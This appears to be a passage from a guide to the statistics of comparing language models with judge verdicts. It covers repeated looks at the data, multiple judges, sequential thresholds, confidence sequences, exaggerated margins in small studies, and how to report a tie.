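After an unresolved result, a team may collect more verdicts, test again, and stop as soon as the difference is significant. Each additional test makes it more likely that the team declares a winner by chance. The table shows how often this happens when two models are equally good and the team tests at the 5% level after each equal-sized batch of verdicts.

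| Number of looks | Chance of a false winner |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

A team that keeps testing as results come in and never sets an end point will eventually find a false winner. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes how the medical statistician showed that ten looks at the data raise the false-alarm rate to nearly 20%. In an example from *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, testing after every observation raises it to 26.1%.

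Testing several judges causes the same problem. If four judges make independent errors and a team tests each judge's verdicts at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false winner is

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

Searching ten separate groups of prompts raises the chance to 40%. Real judges' errors are usually correlated, which lowers these figures. But a team that reports only the judge who found a winner may also be selecting the most biased judge.

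Teams usually run these extra tests after a tie, because a team that is happy with its first result has little reason to collect more data. The tests therefore mostly turn ties into wins, and rarely the reverse.

### Planned looks and fresh data

The simplest remedy is to write down the number of verdicts, the judges and the main analysis in advance, and to test once. Han and Kim, for example, preregistered their hypotheses. A team that wants to look earlier can use a stricter threshold at every look than it would for a single test. Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every look: 2.21% for three looks (*Sequential Analysis*), 1.06% for ten (*Sequential methods and trial protocols*) and 1.58% for five.

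O'Brien and Fleming's method sets a very strict threshold at first and relaxes it at later looks. With five looks, the final threshold is about 4.1%, so the team loses little power if it collects all the verdicts. The method is therefore a good choice when stopping early would save little time or money.

When a team tests several judges or groups of prompts separately, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With four judges, each test has a 1.25% threshold and needs about 36% more verdicts for 90% power. For the 40 benchmark comparisons that Kotawala studied, the correction multiplies the required number of questions by 2.11. The team can avoid the correction by averaging the four judges' verdicts and testing the average once, if it decides to do so before seeing the results.

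A team can search its existing data freely if it then tests what it finds on fresh data. If A seems to win on coding prompts, the team can collect new coding prompts and run a single test at the 5% level. To support a claim about the signals, the fresh data must also include newly trained models.

### Intervals that stay valid at every look

The guarantee behind an ordinary 95% interval holds only at a sample size chosen in advance. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it can fail when the data determine when to stop. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Researchers can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop at any point.

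*CELEUS* (2026) builds such intervals from e-processes, which work like a series of bets against a proposed win rate. The gambler starts with $1. If the proposed rate is correct, the bets are fair at best, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The 95% confidence sequence contains every win rate against which the gambler has not yet reached $20.

One standard version extends the interval by the following amount on each side after n verdicts:

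√((n + r)(5.99 + ln(1 + n/r))) / (2n)

The team chooses r before it starts, and r = 500 gives the narrowest intervals at around 4,000 verdicts. The next table shows an invented study in which a team keeps collecting verdicts after a tie.

| Verdicts | A's win rate | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 52.0% | 48.9–55.1% | 46.8–57.2% |
| 2,000 | 52.8% | 50.6–55.0% | 49.4–56.2% |
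| 4,000 | 51.3% | 49.8–52.8% | 48.9–53.7% |
| 10,000 | 50.8% | 49.8–51.8% | 49.3–52.3% |
| 20,000 | 50.5% | 49.8–51.2% | 49.4–51.6% |

At 2,000 verdicts the confidence sequence still includes 50%, though a team using ordinary intervals would have stopped there and announced that A was better. By 20,000 verdicts the sequence lies inside a two-point margin, and a team using it can report that the models are equivalent.

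This protection requires a much larger sample, because the confidence sequence needs 10,000 verdicts to become as narrow as the ordinary interval is at 4,000. Kotawala found a similar increase for a benchmark of 12,032 questions, where allowing for continuous checking multiplied the required sample by 2.15. The formula also accounts only for noise in the verdicts, so the conclusion applies only to these two models and this judge.

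*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) extends the idea to many models at once and limits the chance of reporting even one false difference between any pair.

Some statisticians reject these corrections. In *Sequential Medical Trials*, Anscombe (1963) argued that conclusions should follow the likelihood principle, under which the evidence depends on the data and not on when the researchers planned to stop. Two teams with the same 5,000 verdicts would then have the same evidence, even if one had looked at its results five times. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies this reasoning to language-model evaluation.

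The argument is coherent, but it does not make false winners less common. Suppose a team starts by treating all win rates as equally likely, checks the results up to five times, and stops when one model has a 97.5% chance of being better. If the two models are equal, the team will still announce a winner about 14% of the time. A developer who wants to limit false winners has to correct for the repeated checks.

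*Knowing When to Stop* also describes stopping once the interval is narrow enough, which largely avoids the disagreement. Near an even split with few ties, the interval's width depends almost entirely on the number of verdicts rather than on which model is ahead, so the rule favors neither model.

### Why a winner from a small study looks too good

Even a study that tests only once can exaggerate a real preference. If the true margin is two points and the study collects 500 verdicts, only a measured margin of at least 4.4 points reaches significance, so every significant result shows a margin at least 2.2 times as large as the true one. Significant results that favour the better model show an average margin of about 5.5 points. About 1.5% of all significant results favour the wrong model.

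A team that plans its next study from an exaggerated margin will also collect too few verdicts. That study will probably miss the preference, and the team may conclude that the preference is not real when it is only smaller than first reported. With 10,000 verdicts, almost every study would detect the two-point margin, and the average significant result would be close to that margin.

A team that keeps testing until it finds a winner also exaggerates the margin, because it stops when the measured margin happens to be high. The earlier it stops, the larger the exaggeration tends to be.

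### What to report with a tie

Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. A useful report of a tie needs only a few numbers. The table gives an invented example for one pair of models.

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Verdicts | 1,616 wins, 1,584 losses, 800 ties |
| Treatment of ties | Each tie counts as half a win |
| Win rate and 90% interval | 50.4% (49.2–51.6%) |
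| Equivalence margin | 2 points, chosen before the study |
| Detectable margin | 2.3 points at 90% power |
| Training seeds | One per signal |
| Judges | Four, each judging a quarter of the prompts |
| Tests | One, planned in advance |

The detectable margin should come from the standard error, not the measured win rate, because power calculated from the measured win rate always looks low for a tie.

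The interval in the example covers only verdict noise. It lies inside the two-point margin, so the team can report that these two models are equivalent according to these four judges. To compare the signals, the team also has to allow for random variation between training runs. If the seed standard deviation is one point, the 90% interval widens to 48.4–52.4%, and the comparison is unresolved even before allowing for differences between judges.

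Singh also recommends reporting how many individual results changed in each direction and releasing the result for every item. For a preference study, that means publishing wins and losses separately, along with each verdict, its prompt and its judge. Other developers could then count ties differently, give more weight to the prompts their own users send, or apply a stricter margin.
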